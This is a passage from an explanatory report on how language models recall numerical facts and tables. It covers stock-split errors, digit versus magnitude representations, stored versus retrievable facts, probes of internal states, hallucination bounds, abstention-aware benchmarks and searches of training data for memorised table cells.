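Stock splits may explain this. When a company splits its shares four for one, each old share becomes four new ones worth a quarter as much. Price histories then usually divide all earlier prices by four, so the recorded share price for a given date can differ between sources. If GPT-4o recalled adjusted prices and the answer key used the original ones, its answers would be too low. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instead suggest that the older prices are diluted in the training data.

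The split explanation is an interpretation, but the companies' public split histories make it testable. The table compares GPT-4o's average errors with those expected if it had perfectly recalled the split-adjusted version of every price.

| Company | First month tested | Actual average error | Expected with all splits adjusted | Expected with only splits up to 2007 adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
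| Meta | May 2012 | +0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Alphabet | August 2004 | −1.4% | −90% | 0% |
| Amazon | May 1997 | −5.9% | −91% | −7% |
| Tesla | June 2010 | −9.2% | −81% | 0% |
| Nvidia | January 1999 | −20.6% | −74% | −24% |
| Microsoft | January 1990 | −25.7% | −31% | −31% |
| Apple | January 1990 | −35.1% | −85% | −30% |

GPT-4o can't have given prices fully adjusted for stock splits throughout. If it had, its average error for Apple would have been about −85%, because the company's four splits since 2000 turned one share into 112. Its answers for Alphabet were almost exactly on the original scale, even though Alphabet split its shares 20 for one in 2022.

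The last column fits much better. GPT-4o may have learned prices from the 1990s mainly from histories compiled after the early splits, and more recent prices from news reports of the time. This would also explain why the errors are smaller for Amazon, whose early splits ended in 1999, than for Nvidia, whose early splits continued until 2007. If dilution of older data caused the errors, they would be larger for Amazon, because its prices go back further.

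The fit is less impressive than it looks, because there are only seven companies and the 2007 limit comes from the same errors it is meant to explain. The explanation doesn't account for Tesla. It also requires most of the price histories in the training data to predate Apple's 2014 split, since later ones would adjust for that split too.

The answer key probably holds original prices. If it had been adjusted for Nvidia's ten-for-one split in June 2024, the model's answers for earlier months would have looked about ten times too high, but they were too low. For months after the training data ended, its eight Nvidia answers were 436% too high on average, as expected if the model had not learned of the split.

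Giving GPT-4o the previous two month-end prices cut its average error for Apple to 5.9%. This fits the split explanation, because those prices indicate the scale, but copying the latest one would also have worked fairly well. Dividing each answer by the true price would be a better test. Answers adjusted for Apple's 2000 and 2005 splits would cluster at a half and a quarter, whereas answers based on vague memories would be scattered.

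### Digits and magnitudes

The kind of near miss may also depend on how models represent numbers. If a model stores 498 as three separate digits, an error in one digit might produce 398 or 418. If it stores an approximate magnitude, wrong answers should be closer, such as 480 or 510, and errors should grow in proportion to the number.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) examined mistakes by Llama 3 8B. In arithmetic with four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one.

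*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found stronger signs that models represent magnitudes. The study compared small models' internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distance between two numbers' states mostly followed their ratio, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. Ratios explained 55–63% of the variation in distance, compared with 8–15% for digit count. But digit count is a crude test of whether models store numbers digit by digit, since 398 and 498 have the same number of digits but differ in the first one.

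*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also recovered approximate magnitudes from a model's internal states. The estimates were almost perfect for artificial examples (R² above 0.998) but much rougher for numbers in scientific papers (R² of 0.51).

The two accounts are compatible. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that several families of models represent numbers as combinations of waves. They could recover the exact value of a number below 1,000 from these waves, usually with over 90% accuracy. Slow waves can carry a number's approximate size, while fast ones carry its position in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier research that attributed these two functions to different parts of the model. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025)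 describes a model with one pathway for the rough size of a result and another for its last digit. A model could therefore get a number's approximate size right and its last digit wrong, or the reverse.

A single wrong digit is weaker evidence than it seems that a model stores numbers digit by digit, because an estimate from the trend can produce the same error. For Pellworth Tools, such an estimate would differ from 498 in exactly one digit about a fifth of the time, as 488 and 491 do. An error in the first digit, such as 398, is stronger evidence because an estimate would rarely be that far off.

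*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models have overlapping representations of related attributes, such as a city's population and area. A model might therefore mix up two columns of the same row. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) finds that when models make arithmetic mistakes, the first wrong digit tends to be small, and attributes this to the frequency of small digits in training text. If the same bias affects the revenue figures that models invent, the second and third digits should contain too many ones and twos. The first digit is less useful for detecting this bias, because real revenue figures also tend to start with small digits.

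Most of these studies used small models and tested arithmetic or numbers already in the prompt, so their findings may not apply to recall. One exception is *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), which asked models for birth years and populations. It found a clear pattern of magnitudes for birth years and a weaker one for population figures, which vary more between sources.

### Right outcomes with wrong details

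A model may also remember an event but not its numbers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that for very highly cited papers, a model usually reproduced the authors' names, while most of its errors were in numbers such as the volume and year. Its accuracy on the year was almost uncorrelated with the paper's citation count (0.04). The study concludes that the model rarely recalls a particular paper's year and instead generates a likely one.

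Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for the same pattern in news events. They gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 1,300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled in 2023 or 2024. In one example, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy for best actress but dated the ceremony 22 September instead of 15 September. An answer scored 0 if the outcome was wrong, 0.5 if the outcome was right but the details contained clear errors, and 1 if everything was right. When the models recalled an outcome, their answers averaged 0.91.

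Bhaskara and colleagues don't report how many answers scored 0.5, but an average of 0.91 means at most 19% did. The grading was also lenient. The model that checked the details had instructions to accept figures within about 10% and dates off by only days, so the Emmy answer would probably have scored 1.

A model that gets the outcome right but the details wrong may be guessing rather than partly remembering. The study's figures imply that about 70% of the questions had the same answer, so a model could often guess the outcome. The prompt also asked for at least two details whenever the model recognised an event, which may have encouraged it to invent them.

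Bhaskara and colleagues also compared recall with forecasting. Models forecast worse on questions similar to ones whose outcomes they had recalled wrongly, but forgetting details made no detectable difference. Outcomes may matter more than details, or the lenient grading may have left too few errors in the details to show an effect.

### Sums within a row

Asking for several figures from the same row can show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose Pellworth Tools had costs of $431 million and a profit of $67 million in 2023, and costs of $396 million and a profit of $61 million in 2022. The tester asks for revenue, costs and profit for 2023 in three separate conversations.

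If the model answers 457, 396 and 61, all three figures are wrong, but they add up and match the figures for 2022. The model has evidently recalled the whole row from the wrong year. If it answers 480, 420 and 45, the figures don't add up, because 480 minus 420 is 60, and none of them matches another year. The model probably estimated or invented them separately. If figures produced this way typically miss adding up by about $30 million, they would add up exactly by chance only about 1% of the time.

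A model can give figures that don't add up without inventing any of them. The answers 457, 431 and 67 don't add up either, but two are correct and the other is the true revenue for 2022. Restated accounts can also break a sum if the model recalls one figure from the original filing and another from a later one. The tester therefore needs to check each figure against other years and filings before counting a broken sum as invention.

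Keeping the conversations separate also matters, because in a single reply a model can make up the revenue and costs and subtract to get the profit. The figures will then add up even if every one is false.

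## Facts withheld and facts invented

When a model gives the wrong revenue for a company or refuses to answer, it may have stored the right figure and failed to retrieve it, or it may never have stored it. The difference matters because more training data can supply a missing fact but may do little to help the model retrieve one it has already stored.

### Stored facts that models can't produce

Calderon and colleagues built their Wikipedia test to separate the two kinds of failure. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they used passages of about 100 words, such as the opening of an article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. They had the model continue the sentence. They also had it read the same passage and answer a question about the missing name, because a model trained as an assistant may continue a sentence in some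 other plausible way.

The four recall questions came without the passage. Two asked for the bassist and two for the band. In each pair, one question used the article's wording and the other used everyday language. Each model answered everything eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage task, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions. Repeating the questions with reasoning switched on gave five profiles.

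| Profile | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

For fewer than 0.5% of facts, models failed both storage tasks but still knew the fact without reasoning, so the storage test seems to miss few stored facts.

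The study covered 13 models from Google and OpenAI. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts for the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% for the one with 27 billion. The largest commercial models had stored nearly all the facts, so most of their remaining errors were recall failures, including over 70% of GPT-5.2's.

Popularity affected Gemini 3 Pro's recall much more than its storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones, or about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. Weaker storage explains only about 3 points of that 24-point gap, and weaker recall explains the other 21. The storage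 gap was much larger in the smaller Gemma models, so the older models that Kandpal and Mallen tested may well have failed on rare facts mainly because they had never stored them.

The scoring rules exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four questions. Suppose a model passes each task and each question 90% of the time, independently. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%, which is close to the results for the best models. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller than this. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%. The two forward questions are the same question in different words, so a model should usually pass both or fail both. The scoring alone therefore can't easily explain why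 GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17% of its stored facts.

The models could evidently recognise some of the answers they failed to produce. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

A passage can also help a model guess. The researchers removed facts that an AI model judged guessable and tested models with reasoning turned off, but a model can guess without reasoning. This would be a serious problem with a cricket scorecard, because the lines above a team's total list every batter's runs. A model could add them up and appear to have stored the total.

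### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on forward ones.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Reasoning might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more often right by luck. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored fact, much as thinking about a band's early days may help someone remember the name of a club.

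If luck were the cause, models would be more likely to get at least one answer right, but not more likely to be right nearly every time. Models trained to reason improved on both measures. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to think step by step, gave at least one right answer more often but became less consistent. This may help explain why a similar instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse at recalling market returns in Kotawala's test.

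It is harder to tell whether a model retrieved a fact or worked it out. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval, since each question needs only a single fact and reasoning helped far more when the model had stored that fact. But if a model hasn't stored a fact, it has probably stored less about the subject in general, so working the fact out would fail more often too. A right answer after reasoning is even weaker evidence of a stored figure for company revenue or unemployment, which can be estimated well from related knowledge.

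### Reading statistics from inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for information that doesn't appear in its output. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, looked for such information at the Bank of England, using economic statistics for regions and companies. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, their main model, each list has 4,096 numbers.

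The researchers gave the model a sentence that stopped just before a figure, such as the population of Orange County, California, in 2019. They took the activations for the last token from the 25th of the model's 32 layers and fitted a linear formula, called a *linear probe*, that converts them into an estimate of the figure. For US counties, they fitted the probe with the true figures from some states and tested it on counties in others. They then compared the probe's estimates with the numbers the model wrote, using rank correlation, which measures how well the estimates put the counties in order.

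The probe usually had a higher correlation than the written answers. Across 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed companies, the difference averaged 0.16 for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The written answers were as good or better for common statistics such as population and unemployment. The probe's advantage was largest for rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue.

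Most of the paper's evidence suggests that the probe makes better estimates rather than finding stored values, despite the claim in its subtitle that language models "know more than they say". The model wrote the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but the probe's estimates didn't reproduce exact figures. For companies, the probe did about as well on most statistics when the text contained only the company's name as when it also mentioned the statistic. Without that mention, it must have relied on general information about the company, perhaps its size or industry.

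A probe can turn such information into a good estimate because its training examples supply what the model lacks. Suppose the activations indicate only that a county is poor and rural. The probe learns from the true figures for other counties that such places have more overdue mortgages, so it can estimate a rate that was not in the model's training data. Fifty examples were enough for the probe to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. A probe trained on other statistics did worse than the written answers, so the activations don't seem to contain the figures in one format that a probe could read for every statistic.

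Rank correlation also puts the written answers at a disadvantage because, except for population, they clustered on a few values. A model that writes "2%" for hundreds of counties can't rank them, even if 2% is a sensible guess for each one.

The best evidence for unexpressed knowledge comes from a version of the method that used no true figures for the statistic in question. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small network on true figures for the other statistics and on the model's own written answers for this one. The network beat those answers by 7.2 percentage points on average, so the activations contained useful information that the answers left out. But the network could have improved on the answers by smoothing out their errors, without finding any exact figure.

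A stricter test would be whether a probe can predict how a county differs from others with similar income, population and location. Those differences would show up in a stored figure but not in an estimate based on the type of county. Kotawala's invented series avoided the problem of telling the two apart, because general knowledge can't help a model rank random values.

Reasoning didn't consistently improve the written answers in Buckmann and colleagues' study. A reasoning version of the model Qwen 2.5 used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary version. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it was plainly estimating, because it considered the national rate and the local economy. The reasoning version did much better only on the three county statistics where the ordinary version did worst.

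### Why missing facts lead to errors

A model that hasn't stored a figure could answer "I don't know", but pretraining favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues put a lower limit on the resulting errors, based on the share of facts that appear only once in training. The limit applies to what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer that is equally likely to be any of the options and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text contains no false answers, though it may include "I don't know", and that each question is as likely to come up in the test as in training.

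Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that concern a fact stated only once. Let E be the smallest number of wrong options for any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then obeys

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

As in their more general bound, δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

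Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the text has left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a tenth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being a new species. Similarly, if a tenth of the training examples concern facts stated once, about a tenth of future questions will concern facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives specific answers to those questions about as often as the text would, but it has to guess them. The bound therefore concerns errors on facts missing from the training text, and the model may have memorised every fact it saw once.

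Suppose a table has 10,000 cells that appeared in training, 2,000 of them once and the rest at least twice. Because s is a share of training examples rather than of distinct cells, it is below 20%. The reasoning in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example uses the share of distinct cells, which would put the error rate at 20% or more. The next table gives the formal bound for a perfectly calibrated model, assuming 900 equally likely values per cell.

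| Training text | Examples (N) | Share seen once (s) | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table, other cells seen twice each | 18,000 | 11.1% | 69.9 points | None |
| One table, other cells seen ten times each | 82,000 | 2.4% | 35.9 points | None |
| 1,000 such tables, other cells seen twice each | 18 million | 11.1% | 3.2 points | 7.7% |

The theorem guarantees nothing for a single table of this size, because the deduction is larger than the share of facts seen once. It becomes informative only for much larger collections. Even then, the error rate it refers to gives more weight to cells that come up often, whereas a tester usually asks about each cell once.

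Real tables also break the assumptions. A company's revenue is related to last year's, so a model can guess it correctly more often than the theorem allows. False figures in the training text raise the error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) explored turning that version into an exact formula, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so Miao and Kearns kept only the general relationship between facts seen once, calibration and error.

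The bound also applies only to *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Such a system wouldn't match the frequencies in ordinary text, but a commercial model doesn't have to.

### How grading rewards guesses

Later training could therefore teach a model to decline to answer, but most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most.

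Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% makes the penalty one point, and a target of 90% makes it nine. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer the cricket questions it had declined, its 25 right and 68 wrong answers would have added 25 points under ordinary grading but cost it 43 with a one-point penalty.

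The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't train models under both kinds of grading to measure the difference. Developers can also teach caution without waiting for benchmarks to change. The two Claude models in the cricket test declined all 110 questions when allowed to, although most benchmarks at the time gave no credit for declining.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar cells

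Teaching a model to decline can fail if the model judges what it knows by the name in the question. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers found internal features that push the model towards saying it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them.

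To test this, they artificially activated the features for familiar names while asking which sport an unknown person called Michael Batkin played. The model, which would normally decline, invented an answer. It made a similar mistake without any interference when they asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. It recognised his name but gave the title of a well-known paper by other people. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had found comparable signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and used them to make the models refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent details about unknown ones.

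A table makes this kind of failure likely, because a familiar row can contain many unfamiliar cells. A model may recognise Walmart but be unable to recall its revenue in 1983. This would explain why models gave Shah and colleagues more wrong figures for larger companies, and why Anthropic's models declined to answer questions about Kotawala's invented series but answered questions about real ones they couldn't recall. Neither study examined the models' internals, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

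The internal evidence has limits too. Anthropic's method studies a simplified substitute for the model, and the researchers say it gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Developers also have to train a model to refuse by default. The models from other companies that gave numbers for nearly all of Kotawala's invented series evidently had no effective default refusal for such questions.

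### Scores when wrong answers cost points

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the score, refusals don't, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, released a new version. The company says it dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version, but only because the questions changed.

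Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. The two rankings differ because Fable 5.1 answers many more questions wrongly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered.

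The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its net score of 54 and its "hallucination rate" of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals. Together, these imply that the model got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. On this evidence, Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, whether by recall or by guessing, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

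The hallucination rate is easy to misread because, like Shah and colleagues' yearly rate, it leaves out correct answers. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, but far fewer than 69% of its answers are wrong. A model can also get a low rate by declining many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

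A model's score can also partly reflect another model's answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, safeguards sent 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Memorised test questions seem to be less of a concern. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, whereas memorisation would have raised the public scores.

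## Checking exposure by searching training data and completing tables

The most direct way to check whether a model saw a figure is to search its training data, which a few developers publish. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its full training data, including about 9.3 trillion tokens for pretraining (Willison, 2025). With a closed model, the tester has to infer from its behaviour whether it saw the table.

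### Searching for one cell

The usual tool is infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them in a fraction of a second. Infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists an index of the full training data of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 models, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It doesn't list one for Olmo 3, so a tester would need another index for that model.

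Suppose the cell is Walmart's revenue for the fiscal year ending 31 January 2020, which was $523,964 million. The tester first has to decide which versions of the number to search for.

| String | Where it is likely to appear | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 523,964 | Annual reports, which give figures in millions | Some matches are unrelated numbers |
| 523964 | Data files | It misses versions with commas |
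| 523.96 billion | Financial news | Other reports round differently |
| 524 billion | General news | It may refer to another company or year |

The company's name also varies. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an open model's accuracy depended more on how often an entity appeared under all its names than on how often the name in the question did. The tester should therefore search for "Wal-Mart" and the ticker symbol "WMT" as well as "Walmart". An infini-gram query can join alternatives with OR and combine those groups with AND, so one search can find any of the names near any of the numbers.

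By default, "near" means no more than 100 tokens apart. Most of infini-gram's indexes use the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, which makes each digit a separate token. A figure like 523,964 takes up about eight tokens with its comma and spacing, so 100 tokens cover only about a dozen such figures. In a long income statement, the company's name may be much more than 100 tokens from the revenue. The online service allows a window of up to 1,000 tokens, and infini-gram's Python package, which runs on the tester's own computer, has no fixed limit. However, a wider window brings in more coincidental matches.

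The tokenizer causes other errors. A search for a cricket total of 125 also counts the first three digits of 1250. A search can also miss a number that follows a dollar sign or a table border, because it usually matches only numbers preceded by a space. A newer version, infini-gram mini, avoids this by matching characters instead of tokens. According to its *API Endpoint*, infini-gram mini covers several public text collections and seven monthly web crawls from 2025, but it can't combine terms with AND, so the tester would have to search for the number and then look for the company's name in the surrounding text.

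A search that includes a common name can return zero matches even when the training data contains the fact. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram checks only a random sample of 50,000 documents unless the tester raises the limit. If five million documents mention Walmart and ten of them give the revenue figure, that 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time. When the number is long enough to be rare, searching for it alone and reading the documents that contain it is safer.

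Someone has to read the documents in any case, because the number might be another company's revenue, or Walmart's revenue in a table that gives the wrong year.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from the model's answer instead of the table cell. It looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and lists up to ten training documents that contain each one. In one example, a model's answer included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same wording in the training data.

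OLMoTrace is less suitable for numbers. A matching stretch can't continue past a full stop, and a decimal point counts as one, so "523.96 billion" can never match as a whole. The tool also keeps only one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer and favours those with rare tokens, so numbers are often passed over because digits are common. If the model answers in a single sentence, the tool may highlight the company's name and leave out the revenue.

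Small differences in wording are a problem for any exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Renamed columns in a table would probably cause the same problem.

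*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also finds passages with similar, extra or missing words. It usually takes less than 0.3 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens and finds copies of test questions that exact searches miss. But its similarity scores are based on meaning, which is risky for tables. In the paper's example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, although they would be different columns of an Olympic medal table. A tester could use this kind of search to find different wordings of the row's label, then look for an exact match for the number.

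### Tables lost in conversion

A table on the web may not reach the model in usable form. Developers convert web pages to plain text before training. *AICC* (2025), which introduces a new conversion program, reports that existing programs often corrupt tables, flatten them into a run of text or drop them. If a program writes out a scorecard column by column, all the team names may come first and all the totals afterwards. The model would then have to count positions to match a total with its team.

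Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that the choice of conversion program changed models' scores on questions about Wikipedia tables by up to 10 percentage points. Those questions test how well a model reads a table rather than what it remembers, but a model is unlikely to learn a cell that conversion has removed. Finding the table on the original website therefore isn't enough, and the tester has to search the converted text that the model was trained on.

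### What a hit or a miss shows

Once the tester has read the matching documents and asked the model for the figure, there are four possible results.

| Search result | Model gives the right figure | Model gives a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| A document states the fact | Probably recall, if the figure is hard to guess | The model didn't store the fact or couldn't retrieve it |
| No document found | A guess, a deduction or recall from a version the search missed | What one would expect if the fact was absent |

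A hit shows that the model could have learned the fact from its training data, but not that a particular document produced the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's matches as causes. A miss shows only that the strings the tester tried don't appear in the training data within the chosen window.

No published study appears to search for individual table cells in a model's training data and then test whether the model can recite them. Liu and colleagues' counts for OLMo-7B concerned general facts. The closest study of tables, *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026), examines Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained on about four million tables to predict one column from the others.

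Tabula-8B was 99.6% accurate at predicting whether women in a US survey had jobs. Gorla and Puduppully searched its training tables and found all 753 rows of the test, with the answers included. Some column names were different, such as "k618" for "kids618", so a search for the exact headings could have missed the rows. They also found daily Bitcoin prices from another test in up to four places in the training data, each with the closing price the model was supposed to predict.

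But the model only had to say which quarter of the price range the closing price fell in, and the question included an adjusted closing price that was usually almost the same. The model could have answered correctly without remembering anything. A comparison with another version of Llama 3, trained on the answer format but not on the tables, is more informative. On 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B beat always giving the most common answer by 66 points, compared with 48 for the other model. On 14 other datasets, both beat it by about 7 points. The larger gap on financial data is consistent with Tabula-8B having memorised widely copied prices, although it may also have learned from its training tables that the two closing prices are usually similar.

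Another of their examples shows why failing to find a record in the training data is weak evidence that the model never saw the answer. One test asked for the weekday of an exercise session, given its date. None of the exercise records were in the training data, but a search for one of the dates together with "Tuesday" found 844 matches in unrelated tables. A team's total or a county's population can likewise appear in many tables besides the one the tester is looking for.

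A study of recall could run the same kind of search on OLMo 2's training data. A tester could group a table's cells by how many documents state each figure, then ask the model for every figure. Accuracy on figures that no document states would show how often the model guesses correctly, and higher accuracy in the other groups would suggest recall.

### Completing a table from memory

When the training data is secret, a tester can check whether the model can recite the table. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed four such tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Elephants Never Forget*. The tests rely on the fact that people often share a table as a CSV file, a text file with one row per line and commas between the values. Copies usually have the same rows in the same order, so a model that has memorised the file should be able to continue it.

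| Test | What the model sees | What it must produce | How it could succeed without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The first few rows | The next rows | The rows follow a pattern, such as consecutive dates |
| Row completion | Several rows from a random place | The whole next row | The rows are sorted, repetitive or similar to their neighbours |
| Feature completion | One row with a value missing | The missing value | The other values determine it, as costs and profit determine revenue |
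| First token | Several rows from a random place | The first token of the next row | One token is very common, or the file is sorted |

The last column shows why each score must be compared with how predictable the table is. Suppose 40% of the rows in a survey start with the same token, and the rows are in random order. Always guessing that token would be right about 100 times out of 250, so a model would need nearly 120 right answers before luck became an unlikely explanation. If the file is sorted by age, repeating the previous row's first token might be right almost every time.

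In an earlier version of the paper, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) suggest comparing first-token answers with a baseline of always guessing the most common token if the rows are in random order. If the order isn't random, the tester can train a simple program to predict the next token from the preceding rows and use its accuracy as the baseline. For feature completion, they chose values that are nearly unique, such as names or measurements with many decimals.

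Both GPT models passed the header test on all six popular datasets that were online before 2021. GPT-4 also completed random rows of four of them, including Iris, a table of flower measurements, and Titanic, a list of the ship's passengers. Neither model showed any memory of random rows in Adult, a table of incomes and personal details from a US census survey, or in a table of California housing. Bordt and colleagues note that people often print a dataset's first rows in online notebooks. A model can therefore pass the header test without having been trained on the rest of the file.

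Even so, when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to invent rows for the housing table, the columns were correlated much as they are in the real data. The earlier paper calls picking up this general pattern learning, and uses memorisation for information about particular rows that the pattern could not reveal. Learning the pattern lets a model make informed guesses in a recall test.

Bordt and colleagues regard a pass as strong evidence of memorisation but say that little is known about how often the tests miss it, since a prompt may fail to elicit a table the model has memorised. The tests also need the data to be in a standard file. A widely copied file of county populations would work, but a company's accounts are scattered across reports with different layouts.

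### The dispute over verbatim completion

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on six open models in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* and concluded that completing rows is too coarse a measure of contamination. None of the models completed any of 250 rows from Adult, and on Titanic they completed between 0 and 12. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B completed 5. The researchers object that the tests provide no rule for deciding which of these scores indicates contamination.

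The variation among flowers within each species gives a baseline for guessing. Someone who always wrote down the most likely set of measurements would expect to get fewer than one row exactly right in 250 questions. Guessing can't explain Qwen-32B's 182, and even Llama-8B's 5 suggest some memory. However, Iris has only 150 rows, so the 250 questions must have repeated some, and Llama-8B's five correct answers may come from two or three rows. With such a small table, a tester should also make sure that the examples in the prompt don't include the row the model has to complete.

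Model size doesn't explain the Iris scores, since Qwen-7B completed 109 rows and Qwen-14B only one. The larger model may have stored the table but failed to continue it in the required form. This supports Silvestri and colleagues' argument that a failure to recite a table shows little about whether the model saw it. The zeros on Adult are less of a challenge to Bordt and colleagues' findings, because they had also found zeros for random rows with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

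Silvestri and colleagues instead use multiple-choice questions with five options. The model chooses either the missing values in a row or the real row out of five. Each version of a dataset has 200 questions of each kind, and the researchers call a model contaminated if it does significantly better than chance on the real version. At least four of six models met this standard on Adult, Titanic, Iris and a table of credit card customers. None did on four other public datasets or on an artificial one that no model could have seen.

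They also altered the tables to find out what kind of knowledge the models were using. Llama-70B chose the following shares of missing values correctly in Adult, where random choice would score 20%.

| Version of Adult | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 72% |
| Like | Each column redrawn separately, so the rows are artificial | 57% |
| Swapped | Each value exchanged for another from the same column | 23% |
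| Obfuscated | Column names and categories replaced with codes | 19% |

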